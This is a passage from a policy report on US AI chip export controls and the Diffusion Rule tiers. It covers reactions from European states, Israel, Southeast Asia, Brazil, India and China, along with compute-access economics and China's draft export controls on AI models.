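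This doesn't mean *g* is seven times larger. Some of the fall probably comes from larger training runs, which cost more. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure also omits reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code.

METR has also investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic had said only that it might soon cross it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also sees a roughly twofold speed-up from AI labour, but thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could limit further gains.

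Other explanations of the same data give AI assistance only a small role. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous post, argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its initial training, then applied two years of human research and a lot of extra compute at once. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) suggests that Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025 came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which had given OpenAI a similar boost a year earlier. If so, the speed-up may be a one-time increase in pace that does not compound.

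Whether the gains spread matters most for countries with fewer chips. Suppose AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. If everyone gets the new methods at once, *g* rises from 2.8 to 8, and the wait for a follower with a tenth of the compute falls from 2.2 years to 1.1. If the leader keeps the methods secret and the follower continues at the old pace, the leader makes two years' progress every calendar year and the follower falls another year behind.

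Reality is probably between these extremes. Frontier developers publish much less about their methods than they did in 2019, but employees change jobs and researchers elsewhere make the same discoveries. Chinese developers also have good models to use in research, but they have fewer chips for running them and testing ideas, so AI-assisted research makes a compute advantage more valuable. That is true even if gw is right about OpenAI, since only a developer with many spare chips could have scaled up so quickly.

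### Whether refused customers turn to China

Brookings predicted that customers denied American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers. Jamison similarly argues that in AI services, restrictions redirect demand to competitors, which tend to stay once they are established.

Buyers have begun to shift to Chinese suppliers for models, but not mainly because they were refused American ones. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models abroad to lower prices and improving capabilities. A company in Jakarta or Warsaw can prefer a cheap model that it can download and modify even if it has access to every American model.

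China has few AI chips to export. Peddie reports that Huawei admitted it could not keep up with demand. TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%* describes 15 Chinese designers of AI chips competing for the same production lines at SMIC, with Huawei taking 43% of the advanced capacity. If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, its foreign customers would together get 88,000 H100-equivalents, less than two of the Diffusion Rule's national allocations. Beijing would also have to allow those exports while its own developers were short of chips.

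The prediction could still come true around 2030, if Chinese memory makers increase production as fast as they hope. A Malaysian operator that was refused a licence in 2026 cannot wait that long, but a government planning its data centres for the next decade might reasonably expect a second supplier.

### A "third way" for the countries in between

CSIS also raised the possibility that Tier 2 countries would build a shared alternative to American and Chinese technology. The Diffusion Rule would have given them a reason to cooperate. A frontier cluster of the size officials expected for early 2026 would have taken the full allocations of seven countries, and the chips would have been spread across those countries unless Washington allowed them to be moved. The rules would still have applied if these countries had designed their own chip.

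Events since then have mostly gone the other way. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which had the money to lead such a project, made separate agreements with Washington. India, Singapore and Israel joined the American-led Pax Silica partnership. This is weak evidence about what strict caps would have caused, because the United States never enforced them and countries such as Poland and India can still buy freely. The five countries named in November 2026 share a new grievance, but they have had less than three weeks to respond.

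A cheaper version of the third way is to share models instead of chips. Several countries could adapt one open-weight model to their languages and laws, and each run it on its own machines. That would depend heavily on Chinese developers continuing to publish their best work.

### Beijing's limits on its own models

The Chinese government has started building a system to control exports of AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed restrictions with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that American models such as Claude Mythos had made Beijing more concerned about protecting its own technology.

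On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026), the draft targets advanced agents and top-ranked foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build other products. It also covers chip design and large computing clusters, so it could affect exports of Huawei's systems as well as exports of AI models.

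Under the proposed rules, foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The rules would cover installing a controlled model on servers abroad, with simplified licensing for open-source technology, and would exempt anything developers have already published. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the licences for open releases as automatic, and adds that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by 22 October to publish models openly and license them overseas. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final rule by early December.

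Beijing is therefore not yet closing the open-weight route, but the draft would make closing it easier, because officials would know about each release in advance and could stop approving releases automatically. The draft is also most permissive about access that a supplier can end at will, and it adds a licensing step for downloaded weights, which keep working in a dispute.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, existing copies would still work, and users could turn to American or European open models. Those users would fall behind gradually, at a rate that depended on how good the alternatives were. Jamison thinks limits on publishing would reduce China's influence abroad, which gives Beijing a reason to use them sparingly.

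### China, rich middle powers and poor countries

American models are ahead of Chinese ones by a matter of months on most tasks, and the controls are unlikely to stop China from reaching any particular capability. The American advantage in chips should last until at least 2030 and could widen the gap in models. If American training compute kept growing fivefold a year and China's threefold, the 11-month gap in the formula would grow to about 20 months after three years. The gap would be wider still if China lost access to rented and smuggled chips, while wider use of distillation or a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking would narrow it.

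Rich middle powers can close much of the hardware gap by buying chips, if the US government allows it. The chips that Saudi Arabia's Humain is authorised to buy are equivalent to about 133,000 H100s, compared with about 320,000 in the frontier cluster that officials expected for early 2026. In theory, that puts Saudi Arabia only ten months behind, but it would still have to recruit researchers able to use the chips well, and would need new licences every few years. Germany needs no licence, so its delay depends more on money and skills. These countries could gain or lose ground within months, because their position depends on investment and political agreements.

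A poor country is unlikely ever to catch up by training its own frontier models. Even with 300 H100s, which would cost about $7.5 million at CSIS's price, it would have roughly a thousandth of a frontier developer's compute. That would put it more than six years behind if it bought no more. Open-weight models reduce the delay to months, as long as capable developers publish them. The shortage of chips to run those models at scale will probably last much longer. Removing the export controls would do little to relieve it, because most poor countries already need no American licence to buy the chips but cannot afford them.

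## Objections from European states and other US partners

The Diffusion Rule mainly targeted China, but it also split the European Union, putting 10 members in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, objected on 13 January 2025, the day the rule appeared. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* argued that selling chips to the whole EU without limits was in America's own interest, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk".

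The European Parliament debated the rule with the Commission on 11 February. The Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) reports that members complained that the rule divided the single market and endangered the EU's common approach to AI. The debate was scheduled without a resolution, so members did not vote on a formal position. A week later the Parliament's trade committee asked a Commission official, Leopoldo Rubinacci, why Washington had treated member states differently. He said the Americans had "simply not given us an explanation", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to know European Commission’s strategy*.

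### A border inside the single market

Companies in the EU can normally send goods from one member state to another without customs checks or an export licence. Under the Diffusion Rule, a dealer in Munich who wanted to sell 5,000 H100s to a data centre in Warsaw would have needed an American licence, and the chips would have used up a tenth of Poland's allocation. A buyer in Lyon would have needed only to certify that it met the conditions for Tier 1.

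The EU could not end the unequal treatment of its member states by changing its own law. Its rules on free movement bind the member states, not the US government, and a dealer that ignored the US licence requirement would have risked losing its supply of chips. According to Standerski, Poland's deputy digital minister, Virkkunen told the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, that discriminating between member states was incompatible with the single market. She wanted all 27 member states placed in Tier 1.

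*Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) reports that EU leaders also worried about the free movement of AI services. The effect on services would have been smaller, since a Warsaw company could still have rented chips in Munich unless it wanted to train one of the largest models. Small chip orders needed no licence either. The division between tiers would have mattered mainly for large projects, several of which were in the EU's Tier 2 countries. *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (Science|Business, 2025) counts nine supercomputers commissioned by EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. Five were in Tier 2 countries, and three more were planned in Greece, Poland and Hungary.

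### What Poland was complaining about

Standerski said Poland was using less than 10% of its allowance, according to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries with restricted* (2025). *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, put the number of advanced chips in the country at about 5,000, mainly in universities and research centres. Chips shipped before 2025 did not count towards the allowance, so Poland could have imported the equivalent of 49,900 H100s in addition to these.

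The cap would have restricted Poland's future growth only if the country bought chips quickly enough. If its 5,000 chips were all H100s and the number doubled every year, Poland would have had 40,000 at the end of 2027, which was within its allocation. If the number tripled every year, it would have reached the limit in early 2027. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) reports that Standerski called the cap a long-term problem and said it made public procurement harder to plan, because a new administration might redraw the map before 2027.

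Most of the public anger, however, was about Poland's rank. President Andrzej Duda complained that the United States had left Poland out of the group it trusted most. According to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said Washington did not understand that Poland was a loyal ally. In its *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025), the Polish computing association PTI cited Polish missions in Iraq and Afghanistan and asked for Poland to be placed in the first category to confirm its role as a close ally.

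Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, was the most candid, but only after the rule had been withdrawn. In an interview quoted in PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*, he said the quota was "five times more than we need" and called the affair a storm in a teacup. He said the existence of categories of countries had annoyed Poland. The complaint was therefore mostly about rank, though Poland also had a reasonable but more distant worry about growth. Rank can still have practical consequences if investors pay attention to it, and Polish officials raised this with the US embassy the day after the rule was announced.

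### Portugal, Switzerland and Israel

The American rule appears to have moved investment from Portugal to Spain, both NATO allies, even though it never took effect. ECO News' *Limited access to chips makes it difficult to attract an AI* (2025) reports that Merlin Properties, a Spanish company building a data centre near Lisbon, removed 72 megawatts from its plans there and added 78 megawatts in Madrid. Merlin cited the American policy as its reason, according to The Portugal News (2025). Since 72 megawatts can power roughly 50,000 H100s, one building full of them could have used Portugal's entire allocation, unless an approved cloud company owned the chips. Spain, in Tier 1, had no such limit.

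Portugal's existing needs were tiny by comparison. Its Deucalion supercomputer had about 130 graphics processors, and Rui Oliveira, who directs the centre that runs it, expected the main damage to be to the country's reputation. In ECO News' *US government to re-evaluate restrictions on Portugal’s chip purchases*, he said people would see Portugal in a different colour from its neighbours on a map and wonder why. The ministries responsible for the economy and for AI would not comment publicly, but a source told the outlet that the government had sent its counter-arguments to Washington.

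Switzerland had more chips at stake. Its Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each with about the processing power of an H100. Together they would equal more than a fifth of the new allocation. Economics minister Guy Parmelin asked whether the reason for the restrictions was security or a wish to slow Swiss development, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. The Swiss science organisation CH++ warned that the country's 20 largest companies could easily use 60% of the allocation. That averages 23.7 million TPP per company over three years, less than the 26.9 million TPP each company could have bought every year without a licence or any effect on the allocation. A large new supercomputer was a better reason to worry. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre was considering an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, though it had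 enough chips for the time being.

Israeli officials were more concerned about defence. Elad Dvir, head of the defence ministry's AI branch, told the Knesset that the ministry was speeding up purchases before the rule took effect, and that Israel was moving away from defence independence. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu raised the restrictions with the new US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and said afterwards that the administration planned to lift them. Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* cast doubt on this and predicted that Washington would ask for something in return. According to Ynet's *Left out of the future*, Orit Farkash-Hacohen, who chaired the Knesset's innovation committee, took the ranking as a sign that the United States did not consider Israel aligned with its vision for AI.

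### Washington's explanation

Raimondo defended the rule in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement, saying it took account of both the security risks and allies' desire to share the benefits of AI. Officially, a country's place in Tier 1 depended on its measures against diversion and on shared security interests, but American officials did not explain how they had applied these tests to individual countries. In a written answer to parliament, Standerski (2025) wrote that US embassy staff could not say which factors had kept Poland out of Tier 1.

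Israel fits the official explanation best. It had discussed a law against technology leaks with the United States, but the Israeli government fell and the process stopped. After the rule appeared, a statement from the economy ministry suggested that Israel did not yet meet US standards. The ministry said it was developing "legislative tools that will meet current US standards", according to Globes' *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?*.

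Poland's defenders point out that the United States trusts it with F-35 fighter jets, but stopping private companies from reselling chips takes different skills and laws from guarding jets on an air base. A member of parliament asked whether the lack of a law excluding high-risk suppliers explained Poland's ranking. Standerski (2025) answered with a list of cybersecurity budgets and response teams, but did not say how Poland tracks the resale of controlled goods. When another member asked what controls Poland could offer Washington as a guarantee, he said only that ministries were analysing the rule. The Polish government had a good case that it was a loyal ally, but it did much less to show that it could stop diversion.

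The Chinese state has large stakes in the Portuguese electricity companies EDP and REN and in the bank BCP, and ECO News considers Portugal's closeness to China the most likely reason for its ranking. Yet in 2023 Portugal effectively banned Huawei from its 5G networks, going further than most EU members. Chinese stakes in power companies are also weak evidence that chips would be diverted from a data centre.

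The pattern across the EU suggests that officials did not assess each country closely. All 13 states that joined in 2004 or later were in Tier 2, along with Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. Holger Hoos, a German AI researcher quoted by Science|Business, could not imagine why Washington would exempt Germany but not Luxembourg. When the United States later named Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as higher diversion risks, it did not include Switzerland, Israel or any EU member. The risk in these countries had probably never been high enough to justify a cap, unless their enforcement had improved a great deal in under two years.

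### Who helped to end the rule

Poland argued both for the EU and for itself. As holder of the rotating presidency of the EU Council, it urged the Commission to negotiate for all 27 members. Polish officials also met the US State and Commerce Departments to seek a better position for Poland, and Gawkowski raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance in Paris, according to Erling. Bertuzzi and Pandiello (2025) report in *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* that the Commission was trying to coordinate a single response and asked member states to tell it about bilateral talks. Ranking countries encourages this kind of separate lobbying, because a country can gain from moving up even if its neighbours do not.

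The Swiss government hired Akin Gump, one of the largest lobbying firms in Washington, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips*. Microsoft also asked the Trump administration to relax the limits on countries including Poland, Switzerland, Greece and Israel, arguing that these countries might otherwise turn to China (Polish Radio, *Microsoft urges U.S. to ease AI chip export restrictions for Poland*, 2025). The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) sent its objections on 12 May, a day before the Commerce Department dropped the rule.

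The department said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", so it had evidently taken note of the diplomatic complaints. But it also cited the burden on American companies, and Nvidia and Oracle had campaigned hard against the rule, so the decision can't be credited to any single government. Some Polish politicians attributed it to a meeting between Trump and Karol Nawrocki, then a presidential candidate. Polish Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025) quotes its Washington correspondent, Marek Wałkuski, dismissing this and pointing to an April report that Trump saw chip policy as a bargaining tool in trade talks.

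### The chip terms in the EU-US trade statement

Chips became part of the trade talks between the EU and the United States. In the joint statement of 21 August 2025, published by the US Department of Commerce, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to work with the United States on technology security requirements in line with American ones. The United States promised to "endeavor to facilitate such exports once such requirements are in place".

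Šefčovič said the deal would give Europe a steady supply of advanced chips, but Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025) concluded that the exports might have to wait for the security rules. European companies could already buy chips without a licence, so this condition would matter mainly if Washington introduced new controls. CEPA's *What the US-EU 40 billion chip deal means* notes that the statement does not guarantee supply or provide a binding way to fund or allocate the purchases.

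The threat of new controls was real. In January, Meyer (2025) argued in *Biden’s AI chip export restrictions give Trump a powerful weapon* that the tiers would give Trump leverage against European technology rules. Trump made such a threat without the tiers days after the August statement, when he said he might restrict chip exports to countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. In November he said that Nvidia's Blackwell chips would be only for American firms, although his government approved large Blackwell purchases for two Gulf companies the same month. Calcara and Meyers consider this unpredictability one of the main obstacles to cooperation.

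Europe has its own leverage because chipmakers everywhere need ASML's lithography machines. Hoos warned that using this leverage could badly damage ASML. Calcara and Meyers think the larger problem is getting EU member states to act together. By April 2026, Sweden and Greece had joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain partnership, but the EU had not. The Netherlands was hesitating to join a group that bypassed Brussels.

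### AI factories, gigafactories and shared machines

The EU is responding to its shortage of computing power mainly by building more. Calcara and Meyers put its share of the world's AI computing power at 4%. The EU's "AI factories" give researchers and young companies access to supercomputers and expert help. The larger "gigafactories" are meant to have more than 100,000 advanced chips each, at a cost of €3 billion to €5 billion. As of April 2026, the Commission was offering support for up to five gigafactories.

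A gigafactory is the clearest example of a European project the tiers would have obstructed. One with 100,000 H100s would have needed twice a Tier 2 country's ordinary allocation, and one with the same number of B200s more than four and a half times as much. A Portuguese or Polish bidder would have needed US approval as a validated end user, while a Spanish one would not. In May 2025 the Commission told ECO News that access to chips was a relevant practical consideration, but it encouraged Portugal to apply.

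The five gigafactories together would have about 500,000 chips, the same number planned for import to the Abu Dhabi campus in one year. They would probably cost €15 billion to €25 billion including buildings, so most of the $40 billion of chips in the trade statement would have to go to other buyers, presumably private data centres. The gigafactories would give Europe more control over who uses its compute, but they would depend heavily on American-designed chips, so they would offer little protection if the US cut off sales.

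Countries that cannot afford a large supercomputer can share one, as they do through EuroHPC. Standerski (2025) described plans for Poland to spend €10 million to increase its part in LUMI AI, one such machine in Finland. At CSIS's price, that would buy fewer than 500 H100s, but Polish researchers would get time on a much bigger machine than Poland could build for the same sum. Finland was in Tier 1, so the chips would not have counted against Poland's allocation. But in a crisis, Finland would control the building and the power supply.

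Sharing among middle powers beyond Europe would be harder, because they would have to agree on who hosts the machine, who gets priority and whose law applies. Calcara and Meyers propose a broader "club" of the EU, the United States and democracies such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose members would build a common market and not use export controls against one another, though they think it unrealistic in the short term. The club would also keep the United States at the centre, so it would suit countries that want more predictable access better than those that want independence.

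Most of Europe's plans came before the tiers. Poland promised 1 billion złoty for AI in November 2024, and the EU announced its first AI factories the next month. The EU's gigafactory plan came three months after the rule, but the EU would have put more of the money into European chips if American control had been its main concern. Philippe Notton, whose company SiPearl designs a European supercomputer processor, called the controls "very good news" because they might persuade policymakers to fund European chips. The EU instead promised to buy more from the United States. The tiers changed some decisions, including Merlin's investment and Israel's defence purchases, but European policymakers mostly used them to argue for plans already under way.

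The argument for European control has since gained better evidence. In June 2026, the American order on Anthropic's newest models cut off users in both Germany, which had been in the old Tier 1, and Poland, which had not, so Tier 1 status would not have protected users. The following month, members of the European Parliament questioned an Anthropic employee about Europe's reliance on American AI, according to IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*.

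## Objections from Southeast Asia, India, Africa and Latin America

Four of the five countries that the United States singled out in November 2026 are in Southeast Asia, and none is in Europe. The fifth is Brazil, the only Latin American country on the list, as Lucas noted in *Brasil é único país latino-americano em lista dos EUA* (2026). Tier 1 of the Diffusion Rule had similarly excluded every country in Africa, Latin America, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and its members had about one eighth of the world's people.

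Writers often call these regions the Global South, a loose political name for the developing and mostly once-colonised countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Group of 77, a United Nations bloc with 134 members, covers roughly the same countries. The term is a poor guide to which countries can get chips. The bloc includes Singapore, which is richer per head than the United States, and Qatar, which has its own chip agreement with Washington, but also Somalia, which is under a US arms embargo.

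Critics from these countries object that Washington ranks them without giving them a say, that the controls hold back their development, that they must depend on foreign companies, and that they are being penalized for what Chinese companies did. These complaints are easy to confuse, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### "Technological apartheid" and "digital colonialism"

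The phrase "technological apartheid" adapts India's older complaint of "nuclear apartheid", which the next section discusses. Applied to chips, it means that a country's legal category decides what it may buy, however well the country behaves. The Diplomat made this argument in early 2025 without using the word "apartheid", saying that the Diffusion Rule implied "a new, two-tiered world order" in which a small group of countries would dominate the rest. Defenders of the rule said that few Tier 2 countries had ever been serious contenders in AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, replied that telling a country "you are not allowed to try" is very different from telling it that it was never going to win.

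The comparison with apartheid fits poorly in some ways. South Africa's government classified its own people by race, for life, whereas the Diffusion Rule put Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in the top tier and Poland and Switzerland in the middle one. A government could also negotiate better terms. But the 120 or so countries in Tier 2, like the people ranked under apartheid, had no vote on their ranking.

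A different charge, "digital colonialism", is older than the chip controls. Michael Kwet's *Digital Colonialism* (2019), which uses South Africa as a case study, argues that American corporations dominate poorer countries by controlling their software, hardware and network connections. It argues that this control lets the companies collect rent and personal data and gives them power over politics and culture. Kwet wanted technology that users control themselves.

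Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias made a broader claim in *The Costs of Connection*, also from 2019. They argue that companies now take data from people's daily lives much as earlier colonisers took land and labour, and they call this "data colonialism". They see China as a centre of this system alongside the United States, and they count users in rich countries among the people it exploits. Their theory is mainly about data, so it has little bearing on who should be able to buy an H100.

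Kwet's argument is more relevant because it covers hardware, but it does not fit a refusal to sell very well. Kwet objected to American companies having too large a presence in South Africa, whereas an export control keeps American products out. A country could have either problem alone, but Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries now have some of both, because the November 2026 rule requires a licence for local buyers and exempts American ones, which makes it easier for American companies than for local buyers to own chips there.

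### India, BRICS and the African Union

India had much to lose from the tiers because its planned data centres far exceeded its allocation, and its government raised the matter directly with Washington. In a joint statement of February 2025, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump promised to cooperate on access to AI processors and to draw up a plan for American AI infrastructure in India. A year later, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, Modi called on the world to democratise AI, especially for the Global South. More than 80 countries and organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, which refers to a voluntary charter on spreading access to the basic resources for AI. India argued for equal access in general while also securing its own supply. It signed the Pax Silica declaration during the summit, and its companies can currently buy chips without a licence.

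Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the United Nations in September 2024, before the tiers existed, that AI was producing an "oligopoly of knowledge". In July 2025 he hosted the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and several other countries. In their declaration, the leaders asked for rules on AI with the United Nations at the centre, and for access and training for developing countries.

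These demands are general, and the group would have trouble agreeing on more specific ones about chips. China, Russia and Iran are under US arms embargoes. The United Arab Emirates has negotiated large purchases, Brazil and Indonesia now need licences, and India and South Africa do not. A change that helped one member might do nothing for another, or bring it more competition for the same chips.

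African governments have concentrated on shortages that exist with or without American rules. The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of July 2024 deals mainly with infrastructure, data and skills. In April 2025, three months after the United States published the tiers, governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion fund for AI in Africa.

### How the five countries responded in November 2026

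Singapore's first concern was its reputation. Within hours, its digital development and trade ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson as saying that Singapore does not condone companies that use their association with the country to get around other countries' laws. The government was also asking affected companies about the likely damage. *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* (Gibson, 2026) reports that it had begun talks with Washington about "trusted access" for local companies.

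Thailand went furthest towards accepting the rule. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, told CNBC that the country was "prepared" and did not want to be a hub for sending American goods on to China. She promised closer checks on companies, especially data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry how it might affect operations and investment.

Malaysia has required a permit for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. On 13 November 2026, three days before the United States announced the rule, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking with customs officials whether companies had re-exported chips, and whether they had done so legally. According to CNA, the Malaysian government's position is that data centres must comply with the American rules.

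Lula's government said it was assessing the impact of the US restriction on chip imports, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). The Brazilian press was more critical than the government. Aragon (2026), in *Brasil na mira da guerra dos chips*, partly blamed Brazil for failing to protect itself against vulnerabilities it knew about.

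The four Southeast Asian governments did not talk of colonialism or apartheid, but that does not show they were content. Each needs American approval for future chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had just warned that it might punish countries that "tolerate evasion", so a minister who attacked the rule would have risked harming the country's data-centre industry. Ang also quotes Serene Nah, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the American data-centre company Digital Realty, pointing out that the rule is still interim. Governments that hope to change the final version have a reason to be polite.

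They also have a reason to negotiate alone. Nigel Green, head of the financial adviser deVere Group, told Gibson that the countries that settle their position with Washington quickly would probably attract most of the next round of projects. Green offers no evidence for this forecast, but it is plausible. If Singapore obtained trusted access and Malaysia did not, some customers would move back to Singapore. Poland faced a similar choice in 2025, but it had the European Commission to speak for all 27 member states. None of the five has a body with comparable power over trade.

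### Paying for another country's conduct

American officials have reason to worry that chips sent to Southeast Asia will reach Chinese companies. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based cloud company, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies through its regional subsidiaries, though it denies this. Indonesian officials raided its Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI requested. Ang cites a Straits Times report that they found unused server racks without processors, which suggests the chips were never installed there.

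Requiring licences for the whole country is still a broad response to suspicions about a few companies. A Malaysian university that has never had a Chinese customer now needs the same permission as a cloud company that rents to ByteDance. The bureau argues that officials often cannot tell in advance which buyers will pass chips on. The Megaspeed case supports this argument, since the company reportedly kept importing hardware after Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

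The case for listing Brazil is much weaker. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department identified no Brazilian company involved in diversion and gave no evidence of a specific case there. Queiroz concludes that the listing is preventive. *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) also reports no explanation for the listing. It gives the most likely reason as a project at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará, where ByteDance is to use a large data centre.

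If Pecém is the reason for listing Brazil, Washington could have controlled the project without listing the whole country. ByteDance already needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere, and the new data-centre licence covers anyone who supplies it with large amounts of computing power. Requiring a licence for all of Brazil makes sense only if officials think sellers will fail to identify the real customer. Most of the new burden falls on Brazilian buyers with no connection to ByteDance.

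Politics could be another explanation. Galão (2026), in *Batalha dos chips e guerra comercial reacendem briga Lula-Trump*, reports that the listing came in a bad week for relations between the two countries. Brazil had asked the World Trade Organization to investigate new American tariffs, and Trump announced that he had told the Philippines to stop buying Brazilian food. Igor Lucena, an economist interviewed for the article, thinks Brazil could end up on other American lists. The timing alone does not show that the chip licence was retaliation, and on the same day Washington listed four Asian countries with which it had no such quarrel. But since the bureau gave no specific reason, Brazilians cannot rule out retaliation, and their government cannot know what it must change to get off the list.

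### Whether the controls hold back development

Export controls are not the reason most poor countries lack chips. A seller can ship H100s to Kenya or Peru without an American licence, but needs one for countries under arms embargoes, such as Sudan. The Oxford count of cloud regions found no H100s for rent in Africa or Latin America when few countries there needed a licence. During a shortage, the controls on China may leave slightly more chips for these regions.

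A rough calculation for Kenya shows how large the other obstacles are. The frontier cluster that American officials expected for early 2026 would have had about 320,000 H100s:

320,000 × $25,000 = $8 billion

320,000 ÷ 700,000 chips per gigawatt ≈ 0.46 gigawatts

The chips alone would cost about 6% of what Kenya's economy produces in a year, and running them would take power equal to nearly a fifth of the country's peak demand. If they made it a priority, many governments could afford a smaller cluster of a thousand H100s, which would cost $25 million and draw about 1.4 megawatts. They would still need reliable power, engineers and enough users to keep the machines busy, none of which depends on American approval.

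The Diplomat's article weakens the development complaint further by arguing that a national limit of about 50,000 chips could not have kept other countries from building good models, since DeepSeek trained a leading one on just over 2,000. That goes too far, because DeepSeek also had experienced researchers and needed chips for its earlier experiments. But anyone who accepts the argument must conclude that the tiers harmed a country's standing more than its ability to develop AI.

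Malaysia and Brazil have a stronger case, because companies there were planning to buy large numbers of chips. Johor alone has more than 8,500 megawatts of data centres in the pipeline, according to Gibson. If companies built all of them for AI, which is unlikely, the data centres would hold about six million H100s. Garekar writes that the American crackdown could "snuff out" the region's boom. That is only a possibility so far, because officials have had less than three weeks to decide on applications.

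The host country's losses would also depend on whom a data centre serves. *Data center no Brasil*, Souza's opinion column on the Pecém project, describes the rule as aimed at computing power that Brazil wants to sell abroad. If Washington blocked such a centre, Brazil would lose construction work, electricity sales and some tax revenue, but few Brazilian hospitals or companies would lose access to AI. ByteDance's large leases in Malaysia raise the same issue. A government may reasonably want income from exporting computing power, as it might from exporting steel, but it should not count every megawatt as AI capability for its own people.

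### Buying from American companies or waiting for a licence

In Brazil, the clearest harm to local capability may be the delay of a public project. The science ministry plans to spend about R$1 billion on expanding the computing power of the national scientific computing laboratory, LNCC, which may need thousands of advanced chips. Queiroz explains that the new requirement covers public and private buyers alike. The laboratory might have to wait for the US government even after the money is approved and a supplier chosen. Under the American exemption, a US cloud company could install the same chips in São Paulo without that wait, in return for monthly reports on the equipment, its processing power, the quantities and the parties involved.

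Brazil's Redata programme, which offers tax incentives to attract data centres, could make the difference more visible. A Brazilian company and an American one could both receive the incentives, but the American one could get its chips sooner.

Brazil may not be able to continue relying on American-owned data centres either. Galão reports that in November Trump said he intended to stop American companies from building data centres abroad and threatened to tax those that went ahead. If he followed through, Brazil would find it harder to host American-owned chips as well as to buy its own. This could affect projects such as the expansions in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro that the American company Equinix announced this year.

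Kwet's theory describes this situation better than it describes the tiers. Brazil can have the computing power, but the easiest way to get it is through companies that answer to another government. But the theory does not explain why Brazil has so few alternatives. Aragon's criticism helps here, because a government that had paid for more public computing power before November would have had less to fear from the licence.

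### The American reply and China's use of the argument

The United States responds that it is regulating a risk and still wants these countries as customers. In a statement quoted in *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the United States was committed to spreading American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes" while keeping others from using it to threaten national security. Officials can add that requiring a licence is not the same as banning exports, and that foreign governments can still comment on the rule.

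This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the United States wants to keep poor countries poor. It is a less convincing answer to the complaint that these countries have no say. The rule took effect three days after its announcement, so Malaysia and Brazil can use the comment period only to object to a requirement that already binds their companies. The risk of diversion also does not fully explain the American exemption.

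Chinese institutions have adopted the language of sovereignty. Fudan University's centre on AI governance wrote in March 2026 that inspections under a draft American rule would mean that data centres on European and Southeast Asian soil were increasingly treated as a US "enclave". It said the United States designs the chips, sets the rules and captures the rents. Washington had already withdrawn that draft, but part of the description still applies because the November rule also requires data centres abroad to investigate their customers for the US government's purposes.

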